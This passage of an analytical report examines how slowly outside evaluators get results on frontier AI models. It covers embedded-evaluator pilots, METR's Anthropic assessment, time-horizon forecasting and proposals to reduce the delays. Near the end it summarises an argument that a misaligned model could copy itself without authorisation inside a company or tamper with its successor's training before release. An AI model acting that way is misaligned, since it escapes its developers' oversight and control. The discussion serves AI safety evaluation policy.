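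| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

These terms could delay or block some of the results that people most want early. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish anything about it. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would learn of an alarming finding about an unreleased model without the public being told.

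Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right, which lets Apollo explain its own limits, an essential part of the deal.

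Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but is also glad that OpenAI did this much when nobody was forcing it to.

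The pilots won't produce quick results. Apollo's four months run into March 2027 if they began with the announcement. The pilots would speed up testing later, if evaluators who already have accounts, equipment and working software could start on each new model the day it exists.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives some idea of what such access yields. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

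METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders can't determine by prompting a public model. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

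*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could also rule out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation for the acceleration.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was literally true but misleading. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

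Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR itself lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

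METR published only a week after the work ended, but 85 days after it began. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July.

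Outside evidence is worth having even when it is late. In an earlier review, on 8 May 2026, 92 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not made an adequate case that the model couldn't automate research. Much of the case rested on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

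METR has also tried testing on a schedule that doesn't depend on release dates. In November 2025, it announced that it would periodically assess whole companies rather than one model at a time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Such a test can cover a model before the public knows it exists. But if METR tested for one month in every six, a model that a company began using just after a round ended would not be covered until the next round, five months later.

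### Estimating a time horizon from other scores

Outsiders with no special access can try to predict a slow result from faster ones. Among models that METR has measured, the 50% time horizon rises roughly exponentially with general capability, so a straight line fits its logarithm:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × capability

Researchers can estimate *a* and *b* from earlier models, then use a new model's benchmark scores to predict its time horizon without running METR's tasks on it.

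One forecaster did this in February 2026, while METR was still working on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. They added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's capability scale, keeping ten tests of agents or difficult reasoning in all. They then fitted the line to eight models METR had measured, giving the more capable ones up to twice the weight of the least capable.

GPT-5.3-Codex had only three scores to put into the formula, and Opus 4.6 had only four. The one benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex got 65% and Opus 63%. The formula still put Opus far ahead, mainly because of its very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that each company had published its most flattering results, and so lowered both estimates by judgment, to about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

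Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro look harder. In the new fit, Codex ranked slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had changed.

METR published its measurements on 20 February. Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon on its chart, which matched the forecaster's first ranking but not the revised one.

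| Source of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Average guess of the forecaster's followers | 7.9 hours |
| Forecaster's adjusted estimate | 8.7 hours |
| METR, 20 February | 14.5 hours |
| METR, after its correction in March | About 12 hours |

The forecast was 40% below METR's first figure and 28% below the corrected one. At the doubling time METR then estimated, 131 days, that error equals two to three months of progress. The forecast is well inside METR's corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is consistent with METR's measurement. It was available sooner and would have been accurate enough for someone who only needed to know whether Opus could do a few hours' work or a few weeks'.

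### When such estimates fail

Two models with similar general capability can have quite different horizons. In Gringras and Salahshoor's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 149.9 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. On METR's January suite, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes and GPT-5's was 214. A forecast from the ECI alone would have given both models nearly the same horizon.

Small errors in capability also become large errors in the estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ECI of 142.0 and had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Comparing it with Opus 4.5 suggests that the horizon doubles about every three ECI points. The ECI's margin of error for a well-tested model is around 2.5 points either way, which multiplies or divides the estimated horizon by about 1.8. METR's own intervals have usually been about that wide, but an estimate from the ECI is also subject to uncertainty in the line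 relating ECI to horizon.

The estimates get much worse beyond the range of the models used to fit the line. A calculation for Claude Mythos Preview turned its lead over Opus 4.6 on the ECI into 2.86 doublings. Starting from 12 hours, that gives

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

That is above even the upper limit of METR's wide interval for an early version of the model, 55 hours.

The same three-point rule would give GPT-6 Astra, about 16 points above Opus 4.5, a horizon of roughly 230 hours, or almost six work weeks. METR estimated about one work week using its November suite. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a sixfold gap is too large to ignore. A line through two models is also crude. A better fit would help, but no fit can show whether the relationship holds for models far stronger than any in the data.

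A forecast like this also assumes that the new model has the usual mix of strengths. If a model is better at long tasks than its benchmark scores suggest, a real measurement would show that but the estimate would not. No formula based on the ECI would have predicted the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work.

### What academics can change

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to post a preprint on the day of submission. This would remove the four or five months that journals typically took in Gabashvili's sample, but the typical paper would still describe a model released ten months earlier.

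Researchers can keep a study current by publishing updated versions of it. They run the same questions on each important new model and add the results, keeping the earlier results with their dates. This takes little work for a set of exam questions but is nearly impossible for a trial with people, because each update would need new participants.

Better reporting lets readers judge how far a result still applies, though it doesn't make the paper appear sooner. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test an existing language model on a practical task. It covers details that reports of ordinary tests leave out, such as the model's exact version and how the researchers ran it. Medicine already has several reporting standards for AI, including one for language models, but they mostly cover clinical trials and prediction models.

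A simple calculation shows why many small details matter. Suppose nine settings, such as reasoning effort, tools and scaffold, each keep 95% of a model's ability. If their effects multiply, the test captures

0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

of what the model can do. At 90% each, it captures 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor, who give this example, acknowledge that real settings aren't independent, since a good scaffold can partly make up for weak reasoning. The true loss could be smaller or larger, and a reader can't begin to estimate it unless the paper lists the settings.

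A checklist works only if someone enforces it. Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors and reviewers to require it, and funders to make grants depend on it and provide API access. Money is probably not the main obstacle for ordinary question sets, since running a thousand questions with 2,000 output tokens each would cost about $100 at GPT-6 Astra's price. Funded access would matter far more for agent tests, where testing one model can cost $20,000.

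### Shared tests and a compulsory wait

Part of the delay comes from outsiders redoing tests that each developer has already run in its own way. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and OpenAI has used a subset of 477. A model that solved 350 tasks in OpenAI's subset and would fail the other 23 would score 73.4% on the subset and 70% on the full set. Anthropic has also averaged results over 5 attempts for some models and 25 for others.

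One proposal is for an independent organisation to run the standard benchmarks for every developer. Companies would hand over a nearly final model at least a week before release, and the organisation would publish the results at launch. A company could have its model tested with its own scaffold, as long as the organisation also published a score with the common one. Car makers have accepted something similar from Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. The proposal would nearly eliminate the delay for routine benchmarks, but a week is too short for most of the slower tests.

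Shared software and disclosure rules are easier to adopt. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Transluce plans to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI under the AEF-1 standard, so readers can see what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

A compulsory wait would give testers more time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

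A 60-day wait would have been enough for most of METR's horizon measurements up to early 2026 and for Epoch AI's October test on its own work. Ninety days would also have covered METR's result for GPT-6 Astra, which took 77 days, but not Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, which took 120 days for Claude Fable 5, or the laboratory trial with novices, which took about 240. The wait would also be wasted unless testers had the model from the first day and had hard enough tasks, which METR lacked in the summer of 2026.

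### Whether release is the right place to start

Hobbhahn's objection, that a model can do harm before the public gets it, applies to every remedy timed to release day. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that a misaligned model could make an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor's training, long before outsiders get the final version. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can test through an API.

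The break-in at Hugging Face supports this. Apollo points out that testing a final version shortly before release could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo was already trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its account of the incident is accurate.

The argument is weaker for harm that people do with a model. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital usually can't use a model until its developer releases it, unless someone steals it first. The hospital's security staff therefore still need a warning most urgently in the days after release. An evaluator inside the company could warn them on release day, but only if the contract lets the evaluator publish the warning.
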